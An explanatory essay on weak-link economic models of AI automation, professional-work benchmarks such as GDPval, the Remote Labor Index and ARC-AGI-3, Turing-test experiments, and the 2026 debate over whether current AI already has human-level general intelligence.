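When the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, a worker who does nine tasks perfectly and the tenth at half quality produces only half of the possible output, even though average quality is 95 per cent. If the tenth task is worth nothing, the whole output is worth nothing. Success rates over a long task multiply in the same way, but here the factors are different parts of a job.

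The model also implies that improving the weakest task becomes more valuable as the others improve. If the other nine tasks are each at 80 per cent, raising the tenth from 50 to 100 per cent adds only 0.07 to output, but if the other nine are perfect, it adds 0.5. So the better AI gets at everything else, the more a developer can earn by supplying the missing ability.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, added the worker's time to Kremer's model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks, so when a machine takes over some of them, the others get more attention. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the algebra, in which the quality of a task is proportional to the time spent on it. Take a job with ten equal tasks, of which a machine takes over nine. The worker now spends ten times as long on the tenth and does it ten times as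 well. If the machine's quality is r times the worker's old quality on each of the nine, output rises whenever

r⁹ × 10 > 1, or r > 0.77.

The machine can therefore be more than a fifth worse than the worker at nine tasks out of ten, and the result still improves. This estimate is generous, because ten times the time rarely makes anything ten times as good. A doctor who spent ten hours explaining a diagnosis would not explain it ten times better than a doctor who spent one. If extra time made no difference, the machine would have to match the worker.

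Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when machines do part of their job, and that the usual forecasts of job losses, which add up the tasks AI could do, are too high when tasks depend on each other. Imas points out that this protects only jobs with many tasks. A company that pays to automate one of twenty tasks still needs the worker for the other nineteen, but automating the last remaining task saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants. One reader of Imas's essay added that a worker in such a job would become increasingly valuable until the job suddenly disappeared. If that is right, high wages for the work machines can't yet do don't show that this work is safe from automation.

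### Weak links in a whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to an entire economy. They combine the output of all tasks using a form of the generalised mean that Fourati applied to test scores. Its exponent depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is a weak link, and total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

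Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of GDP, and nothing else changes. GDP then grows by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Tasks automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

With Jones and Tonetti's main value of 0.3, infinitely good software would add less than 1 per cent to GDP. The infinite automation of half of all paid work, roughly the work people do at a computer, would add less than 20 per cent. The last row shows how much the result depends on σ, since the same 95 per cent can produce anything from a modest boom to a transformed economy.

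Because the formula assumes that "nothing else changes", it leaves the people and machines that used to do the automated tasks idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the exponent would become 1/(1−σ). With σ at 0.3, automating a third of GDP would then raise output by 78 per cent instead of 19, and automating 95 per cent would raise it 72-fold. Accountants can't quickly retrain as electricians, so the short-run effect is nearer the lower figures.

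Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. If machines keep improving relative to people as fast as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless there are tasks that only people can ever do. Jones and Tonetti ran the slower simulation once with a few per cent of tasks permanently out of reach of machines, and again with every task eventually automated. The two paths look the same for 75 years, so nobody could tell from the growth figures in that time whether some tasks would always need people, even though this determines where the economy ends up.

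The historical estimates behind this are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks machines had taken over each year, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". By their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's figures are double the true ones, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to weak links. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it expects AI to automate tasks sooner than in even his fastest simulation. They disagree about how long the weak links will last, which the weak-link formula can't determine.

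Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, since anyone who wants to break a chain needs to damage only one link. A system that is superhuman at hacking but poor at everything else could do little of an economy's work and still damage that economy greatly.

### Separate tasks and whole projects

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI with paid professionals, and for much of 2026 they gave almost opposite impressions.

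GDPval tests AI on separate work tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn real pieces of their work into tasks. A typical task consists of a request and some files, and the response is a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other experts in the occupation then compare the AI's version with the professional's, with both unlabelled. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. The best of the seven models in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 per cent. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

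Later results for a variant of the test are Elo ratings. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), Claude Fable 5 is 266 points above GPT-5.5, so by the usual formula it would win about 82 per cent of comparisons between the two. Current models would therefore probably beat or tie with professionals more than 84.9 per cent of the time.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole freelance projects instead. It has 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Each includes a client's brief, the input files and the work a freelancer delivered. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, by the standard of what a paying client would accept. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects.

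In 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 per cent on GDPval but only 6.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. One reason is that a project has several parts, and a client can reject all of it over one of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a client who wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different stone, delivered as a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Claude Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked careless, and a client would not have accepted it. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it should have been rendered from was crude and unfinished.

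Multiplication alone can't explain the gap, though. If GPT-5.5 got each part of a project right 84.9 per cent of the time, the project would need 17 independent parts to bring the success rate down to 6.3 per cent, and few freelance projects have that many. The two tests also cover different work. GDPval is mostly office work, while the Remote Labor Index has a lot of 3D design, architecture, video and audio, for which an agent has to operate specialist software and judge the result by eye or ear. Length seems to matter less. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on index projects that took people longer. Models could finish some long coding and digital art projects in minutes but couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game.

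Scoring the same work twice, once with partial credit and once for full completion, gives a fairer view of the effect of requiring the whole task. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* does this for 122 long professional tasks. The leading system, Gemini 4 Carbon, earns 77.4 per cent of the marks on average but fully passes only 45.9 per cent of the tasks. Choosing harder tasks can lower scores further. On *GDPx*, which Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built from especially hard work in fields such as chip design and law, the best model scores 12 per cent.

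GDPval's tasks are also easier than the same work in an office because the instructions include everything the model needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The benchmark also excludes work that requires talking to other people or using a company's own software. The Remote Labor Index is closer to real work, but its tasks start only after somebody has found the client and agreed on the brief, so even a score of 100 per cent would not cover a freelancer's whole job.

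Scores on the index have risen quickly. The best result went from 2.5 per cent to 4.2 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6, then to 15.8 per cent with Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best model's failure rate was therefore 59 per cent, whereas in April MIT FutureTech could still cite a rate above 95 per cent. Part of the gain comes from better software around the models. By mid-2026 the testers were using a second agent to criticise the first one's work until it improved, and allowed up to 24 hours for each project.

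The best result rose from 2.5 per cent to 41.3 per cent in 13 months, a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. Another 27-fold increase in the odds would bring it to 95 per cent around the end of 2027. This assumes that the remaining projects are no harder for AI than those it can already do, which Bar-Hillel would have disputed. But critics who argued in 2025 that whole projects were different from tasks now have to explain why AI can do two in five of them.

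### Human help with AI-written code

Even within one occupation, such as software development at AI companies, how much of the work AI appears to do depends heavily on the measure. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

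The first figure measures code and the second measures changes, but neither measures human time. Suppose 12 per cent of changes need no human work, and each of the other 88 per cent takes an engineer a quarter as long as before. Human time per change then falls to 0.88 × 0.25 = 22 per cent of what it was, and each engineer can handle 4.5 times as many changes. If the engineer's part instead takes 90 per cent as long as before, the same 88 per cent share gives only a 1.26-fold gain.

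Coding is also only part of AI research. If researchers spend 40 per cent of their time on code, doing all of it instantly would speed them up by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, and experiments would still have to wait for computing power. So AI could write most of the code without a visible jump in progress. This may be changing. In late November The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader of the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

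### "Most", "virtually all" and "every"

Forecasts of when AI will match people depend heavily on how much human work the question includes. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answers, assuming it happens this century, were 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). The AI Futures Project, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), gave a chance of between 35 and 65 per cent that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its members also think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

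An invented example shows how far wording can move a date. Suppose AI matches professionals in half of all occupations at the start of 2028, and the number of occupations left halves every two years. The milestones then come at these dates:

| Milestone | 100 occupations | 800 occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Most | 2028 | 2028 |
| 95 per cent | 2034 | 2034 |
| All but the last one | 2039 | 2045 |

Forecasters who agreed completely about AI could therefore give dates 17 years apart. Of the three, only "every" has a date that depends on the length of the list, so dividing the same work into more occupations makes that date later.

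Wording explains only part of the difference between the two real forecasts. Beating top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile, yet the AI Futures Project expects it much sooner. The institute also asked its questions in April and May, before the acceleration that Amodei described. The deeper disagreement is over whether AI will master the remaining occupations one at a time. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, the halving time in the example could shrink from two years to a few months, and "every" might follow soon after "most".

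A more basic problem with forecasts about "everything" is that nobody has listed what people do. Am I Stronger Yet's *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* makes this complaint and suggests some things that benchmarks miss, such as planning a child's summer around camps, friends and relatives. It opens with a joke that AI may solve the Riemann hypothesis before it can reliably plan a weekend in Boston. Williams reported that in November 2026 AI solved the hypothesis with a mathematician's help.

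### Working around the missing part

Employers can change a job to suit a machine, so they don't have to wait for one that can do the whole job as it exists today. Dockside cranes never became able to handle sacks, barrels and crates of every shape as dockers did. From the 1950s, shipping companies made that ability unnecessary by packing goods into standard steel containers.

A firm can collect the part of a job that AI can't do and give it to fewer people. In May 2026 Amodei said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, asks when this would happen. If a firm has 100 lawyers and AI takes over 90 per cent of their work, the rest is full-time work for ten. The firm needs all 100 only if it gets ten times as much business, or if clients will pay for much more careful work on the remaining part. Most of the people who used to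 do a task can therefore lose their jobs even if AI never becomes able to do it.

Firms can also redraw the boundaries between jobs. In Gans's example, AI starts to read scans, and a hospital has to decide how to assign the radiologist's remaining work. It could create one broad job that includes both talking to other doctors and supervising the AI, or split these tasks between two specialists.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a series of steps, some of which AI can do in an unbroken chain. In this model, it can make sense to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose AI can do steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 of a report, a person is better at step 3, and each handover takes 20 minutes of explaining and checking. If the person needs 30 minutes for step 3, giving them that step takes 70 minutes of staff time, including the two handovers. Letting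 AI do all five steps and checking once at the end takes 20 minutes. The firm will therefore give AI the whole report, even though AI is still worse at step 3, unless the person's better version of that step is worth the extra 50 minutes.

This works best when people know in advance where the missing part will come up. It would not have helped on the 1995 drive across the United States, because the missing 50 miles were unpredictable. Waymo found a partial answer by limiting where its cars drive and keeping remote workers on call.

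## From matching most abilities to being equivalent to a human

An employer who reorganises a job around a machine doesn't have to decide whether the machine is equivalent to the person who used to do it. Anyone who says that AI is already equivalent to humans does, and people make at least four different claims with that word:

- Conversation: nobody can tell the machine from a person by talking to it.
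- Abilities: the machine has every mental ability that a typical adult has.
- Jobs: the machine can replace a person in any job.
- General intelligence: the machine is generally intelligent, as people are.

One missing ability refutes the claim about abilities, because that claim covers all of them. It doesn't refute the claim about general intelligence, which depends on breadth. Somebody who has visited 90 countries is well travelled even if they have never been to Portugal, but they can't say they have seen all of Europe.

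For jobs and conversation, whether a missing ability matters depends on which ability it is. A critic of the claim about jobs has to find an ability that some job requires and that no employer can work around. A machine that can't recognise a tune could still replace an accountant, but not a piano teacher. In conversation, a missing ability matters only if a question exposes it, so the result depends on who is asking and for how long.

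### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and must decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

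The 70 per cent was only a forecast, though people often treat it as a pass mark. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that Turing's own standard was a comparison with a game in which a man pretends to be a woman. The machine does well if questioners go wrong as often with it as with the man. Turing said in a 1952 radio discussion that he thought it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass.

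The two dates are compatible, because five minutes is very little time. Suppose a questioner who catches the machine out always identifies it, and one who doesn't has to guess. If the chance of catching it out in five minutes is c, the chance of a right answer is

c + (1 − c) ÷ 2,

which comes to 70 per cent when c is 40 per cent. After an hour of equally good questions, the chance that the machine has survived is 0.6¹² = 0.002, and the questioner is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A machine could fulfil Turing's 1950 forecast exactly and still have almost no chance against someone with an hour to spare.

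*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the best-known recent version of the test. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then chose the human. The judges were undergraduates and paid online workers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Over 254 games, judges chose it as the human 73 per cent of the time, so they were right in 27 per cent of games, far below Turing's 70 per cent. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same kind of instructions, was chosen 56 per cent of the time.

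Much of this came from the instructions, in which a person had already worked out what appearing human would take. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* reports that without the instructions GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent, not very far above the 23 per cent for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. Bergen concluded that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

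Passing with 73 per cent is also odd, because it means the judges noticed a difference between the machine and the person. If they couldn't tell the two apart, they would have chosen the machine about half the time, and over 254 games chance would rarely have moved that figure by more than six points. Instead they usually mistook the machine for the person, so anyone who had learned to vote against the more convincing partner would have been right in 73 per cent of games. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) similarly argues that a machine should never outperform people at this test and that the best possible score is 50 per cent. By this argument, GPT-4.5 was not indistinguishable from a person, although it was very good at deceiving ordinary judges for five minutes.

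### Longer games and better questioners

Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 15-minute games and 205 new judges. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which judges took for the human 59 per cent of the time. LLaMa got 56 per cent, the same as before. The extra ten minutes therefore made no difference for LLaMa, the only model they tested at both lengths, which suggests that these judges had no good questions to fill the time with.

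Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. They ran the game in person at a New Zealand university, with no time limit, and 36 of 37 questioners correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. Only 16 of 37 were right in the man-and-woman version, so the machine failed badly by Turing's standard. Games against the machine took 14 minutes on average, and the researchers suspect that short time limits explain the positive results in other studies.

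Their data give that explanation little support, since judges were not significantly more accurate in longer games. The choice of model and instructions probably matters more. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023 and was instructed to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges chose GPT-4o, a similar model given no persona, as the human only 21 per cent of the time.

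The questioner's knowledge seems to matter too. An earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting them. Judges took the best version of GPT-4 for a human 49.7 per cent of the time, and took real people for humans only 66 per cent of the time. None of these experiments combined a 2026 model, an expert questioner and several hours of questioning, which is the most important test of the claim about conversation.

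The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that a well-prepared questioner would always win against a machine that hadn't lived a human life. Before the game, the questioner asks a group of ordinary people to rate odd suggestions from 0 to 10, such as "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star, or a grand piano as a wheelbarrow. People tend to give similar answers without being able to explain them, because the answers depend on many associations from a lifetime of experience. The questioner then gives both players the same list and picks as the human the one whose ratings are closer to the group's.

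A questioner who asks enough questions can detect any steady difference from people, however small. If the human's rating is the closer one only 55 per cent of the time, a questioner who goes by the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time with 100 questions and about 99.9 per cent with 1,000.

French's claim that a machine could not learn these associations without living a human life looks much weaker now. The computer scientist Peter Turney replied in 2001 that a program could estimate such ratings from how often words occur together in a large amount of text, and language models learn from far more text by far better methods. Still, French's argument needs only a small difference between a machine's ratings and people's, and nobody trains models to reproduce the exact spread of human ratings on questions such as how well a piano would work as a wheelbarrow.

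But French didn't think that failing would prove a machine unintelligent. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The islanders decide that something flies if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats fail this test even though they fly. Similarly, a question about teddy bears that exposes a machine refutes the claim that it can converse like a human, but not the claim that it has general intelligence.

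### The case in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. The four academics come from philosophy, linguistics and computer science. In the passages that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, they start from the idea of a system that can do "almost all" the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but say that we recognise clear cases without one. For example, people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at sums.

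Erika Johnson, who described the article for UC San Diego, sets out their three tiers of evidence:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues held that leading models had reached the first two. They don't require the third, since hardly any people reach it.

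They reject the demand that a machine know everything or solve every problem for the same reason. No person can do this, so they say critics who ask for it are asking for superintelligence. They answer objections about particular gaps by pointing to a person or an imaginary being with the same gap. Language models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models wait for someone to give them a task, but so did the Oracle of Delphi. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year.

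This reply works well against anyone who treats one gap as decisive, but less well against several gaps at once, because Hawking had only one. It is harder to find a familiar case that matches a being with no body, no goals of its own, no lasting memory of its conversations and a need for vast numbers of examples to learn from.

The tiers also rest on the assumption that anyone who reaches the expert level has all the abilities below it. That is roughly true of people. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one commenter described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked language models to draw a possum with five body parts labelled. The models drew the possum well but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. No human olympiad medallist would do that. Another commenter thought this was probably an engineering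 problem, because developers had trained the image and language parts separately, and expected a solution within one to three years.

### The replies to the *Nature* article

Several critics objected that behaviour is not enough. The philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote on Daily Nous that a big enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible conversation, would behave like an intelligent being without having any intelligence. This is logically right, but it is a weak objection to actual machines. With only ten plausible choices for each word, a conversation of 100 words could go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that such a table is impossible and says the point is conceptual.

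Maudlin's other argument is better. In a grocer's shop, we can recognise an apple at a glance and are almost always right. If we knew that many people were working hard to make imitation apples, a glance would be much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues say that we credit other people with intelligence because of how they behave and should treat machines the same way. But the same behaviour can be strong evidence in one case and weak in the other, depending on what else could have produced it. A school pupil who explains a proof has probably understood it, whereas a model may have been trained on a hundred explanations of it. This is a good reason to test models on new problems, but a much weaker reason to disregard the results when the models succeed.

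Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, went further, arguing that intelligence is the best explanation we have for what people do because nobody fully understands how human minds work. But we do know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and Vannacci argued that this explains their behaviour without appealing to intelligence. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for.

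No machine could meet that standard, because a computer's mechanism accounts for everything it does. People couldn't meet it either if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Knowing that developers trained a model to predict text doesn't tell us how it predicts text. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers "do not understand why we were successful".

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of another reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI means. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in new situations, which high scores on known tests don't establish. Their most useful evidence is an experiment in which people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. The final ratings often matched, but they didn't show how people and models differed when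 the evidence was thin or mixed. People often held back, while the models tended to give confident answers anyway.

They also mention pigeons that psychologists trained to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons succeeded with photographs they had never seen, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that this doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning. But we know how limited pigeons are because they fail at nearly everything else. If a pigeon could also discuss the photographs and write a program to sort them, the comparison would be weak. The argument therefore depends on what AI can and can't do.

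Todd's verdict, written at about the same time, rests entirely on that. Besides projects of more than a couple of days, Todd listed three kinds of things at which AI was worse than almost all humans:

- finding its way around visually, as in navigating some websites or piloting a drone
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat it, for example when running a vending machine
- learning from experience over more than about a week, and knowing how sure it is of what it says

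A common answer is that the intelligence is already there and only the software around the model is missing. Todd doubts that this is true of every gap, and adds that even if it were, we don't have AGI until someone finishes building it. The same goes for the possum. Someone who says "it's only an engineering problem" may have a good argument that AI will soon have an ability, but they concede that AI lacks it now.

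Todd mostly agrees with Chen and colleagues about what the models could do, but not about what to call it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. The claim held only for definitions based on task performance. It failed under Google DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks and colleagues' profile and definitions based on learning new skills, and the economic evidence was too thin to decide. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The verdict on learning new skills relied partly on a best score of 24 per cent in a 2025 puzzle competition, and that kind of evidence has since changed completely.

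### Easy for people, hard for AI

The puzzles come from François Chollet, an AI researcher with his own criterion for AGI, which is that it hasn't arrived as long as people can still find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He distrusts scores on familiar tasks because, as Krakauer summarises his 2019 argument, enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. His ARC-AGI tests therefore use problems that nobody has practised, and a new version appears each time AI gets good at the last one.

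People can solve every one of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions. The best results of AI models changed very quickly in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and the leaderboard, ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
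| GPT-6 | September | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100% |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97 per cent in November, so this is not one company's trick. (GPT-6 Astra did much worse with the standard testing software.)

The organisers had expected that even if AI solved the games, it would need many more moves than people to work out the rules. They had tested about 500 members of the public, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of the levels. On average it used about half as many.

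ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove this, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. For the next tests it is considering open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Most people can do neither, so such a test would no longer use tasks that are easy for people. Tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI may be getting hard to find, at least on a screen. Physical ones are still easy to find, such as making a sandwich, which was also on Todd's list of things AI couldn't do.

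Chollet's criterion tests the claim about abilities, because AI fails it if there is a single task that is easy for people and that AI can't do. It is an odd test of general intelligence, since it only uses tasks that are easy for people. People would never pass the reverse test, which would use tasks that are easy for AI, such as summarising a 500-page report in a minute.

It also doesn't measure how much is missing, because designers look for failures on purpose. If AI failed at one everyday task in 100,000, designers would keep finding examples for years, although a user might go months without seeing one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, with no single capacity behind it. On that view, neither a bizarre failure nor brilliant success at one kind of task shows whether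 a system has general intelligence.

### What has become of the missing abilities

Solving unfamiliar puzzles is the clearest case of an ability that critics said AI lacked and that it has since acquired. Conversation is a more limited case. In the 2023 Turing test, judges took GPT-4 for human much less often than they did real people. Two years later, judges took GPT-4.5 for human more often than real people, but only in short games and when it had been told how to behave.

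The same has happened in original mathematics. In early 2026 Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI's solutions to some open problems because the models had mainly recombined known techniques and some of the problems were unsolved only because few people had tried them. Neither reason applies to the Riemann hypothesis, although a mathematician worked with AI on the proof.

Models have partly succeeded at long projects. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggled with long chains of reasoning, and Todd set the limit at a couple of days. By November the best models could finish software tasks that take a person about a week, though not reliably. This is little evidence that they could handle Todd's example of organising a contractor, which involves phone calls, changes of plan and missed appointments.

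The ability AI most likely still lacks is lasting learning from experience. Astra learned the rules of a new game within a session, and stored notes can carry facts from one day to the next. But a person who does a job for a year gets better at it in ways they couldn't write down, and there is little evidence yet that AI does.

So critics have a poor record of predicting that gaps will last, though they have been more reliable about whether gaps exist. Anyone who argues from AI's successes that it is equivalent to a human also has to show that a single system can achieve them. GPT-4.5 fooled the judges, Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, and GPT-6 Astra was the first to nearly complete ARC-AGI-3. Each of the current models could probably do most of this, but the best results from several models don't show that any one of them can do it all.

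### "No human can do everything either"

Chen and colleagues' main answer to the objection is that no single person has every human ability. Whether it works depends on which abilities the critic is asking for. Take three adults and a machine:

| | Remembers last week | Drives | Swims | Does algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Cleo | yes | no | yes | yes |
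| Machine | no | yes | yes | yes |

Ana, Ben, Cleo and the machine each have three of the four abilities. If a critic demands all four, the machine fails, but so do the three people, and the answer is a good one. The answer doesn't work if the critic demands only what every adult in the table can do, because then the people pass and the machine still fails. Most of Todd's examples are of this second kind, such as organising a decorator and learning on the job, which almost everyone can do.

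A better answer is that people who lack one of these common abilities can still be intelligent. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and he could never again form lasting memories of what happened to him. He could hold a conversation but forgot it within minutes. Yet two years later he scored 112, a little above average, on an intelligence test. Nobody would say he had stopped being generally intelligent.

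Molaison also needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life, and he could not have done most jobs. His memory loss refutes the claims about abilities and jobs, but not the claim about general intelligence. If an AI lacks only lasting memory, its defenders can fairly call it generally intelligent, though employers can fairly refuse it a job that depends on remembering clients. But Molaison kept what he had learned in his first 27 years, including how to live among people, so he is a poor precedent for a machine that lacks several abilities at once.

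The claim about jobs is the furthest from true. Todd takes OpenAI's definition to mean that you would prefer to hire an AI for almost any job, and he thought this was clearly false in early 2026. It is still false, since the best model completes about two in five freelance projects to a client's standard and plumbers are at little risk of being replaced. Todd's version is also stricter than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", which AI could match while many jobs remain out of reach. Todd sensibly leaves out work that people value because a human does it, because an AI that can't replace a priest, for example, doesn't necessarily lack any ability.

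### Moving the standard

Defenders of AI often complain that critics change the test whenever a machine passes it. Chess once seemed to require real intelligence, then conversation did, then solving unfamiliar puzzles. Sometimes the change is justified. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, so it would have been silly to keep treating chess as a test of general intelligence after that.

There is a simple check on whether a critic is being fair. If failing a test counts against a machine, passing it has to count in the machine's favour. Suppose a critic thinks that there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is generally intelligent and a 30 per cent chance that it will pass a certain test, and would lower the 20 to 10 if it failed. The average of the two possible later opinions, weighted by their chances, has to equal the present opinion:

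0.2 = 0.3 × x + 0.7 × 0.1.

So x, the critic's opinion after a pass, must be 43 per cent. A critic who says that a pass would prove nothing can't use a failure as evidence either. Anyone who cited the scores below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in May should have become noticeably more impressed in September. ARC Prize was consistent in this way. It said in advance that a perfect score would fall short of proof, and it called a nearly perfect score a major milestone.

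Defenders also move standards, usually by lowering them. In 2014 the organisers of a Turing test announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. They had treated Turing's forecast of 70 per cent as the pass mark, and the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its ignorance and poor English. If Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right about the history of the term, the *Nature* article lowered the standard for AGI too.

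### Human yardsticks and other ways of doing things

Chen and colleagues say that some objections reflect "anthropocentric bias", the habit of demanding human features that intelligence doesn't need. Their main example of such a feature is a body. They mention an alien who communicates only by radio but whom people would surely call intelligent.

On Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues chose to define general intelligence by what humans can do, and many human tasks involve moving about and handling things. The radio alien may well be intelligent without meeting that definition. Will Conner added that the serious argument for bodies is that an intelligent being has to act on its surroundings and learn from what happens. He also noted that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals. The "almost" in "almost all cognitive tasks" gives Chen and colleagues some room,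 but they would need to say how much.

The charge of bias is much stronger when critics object to how a machine does something. Chess programs made up for weaker judgement by examining far more positions than a person could, and they won. Where only the result matters, it makes no sense to insist on the human method, or to object that a model relies on stored notes instead of memory.

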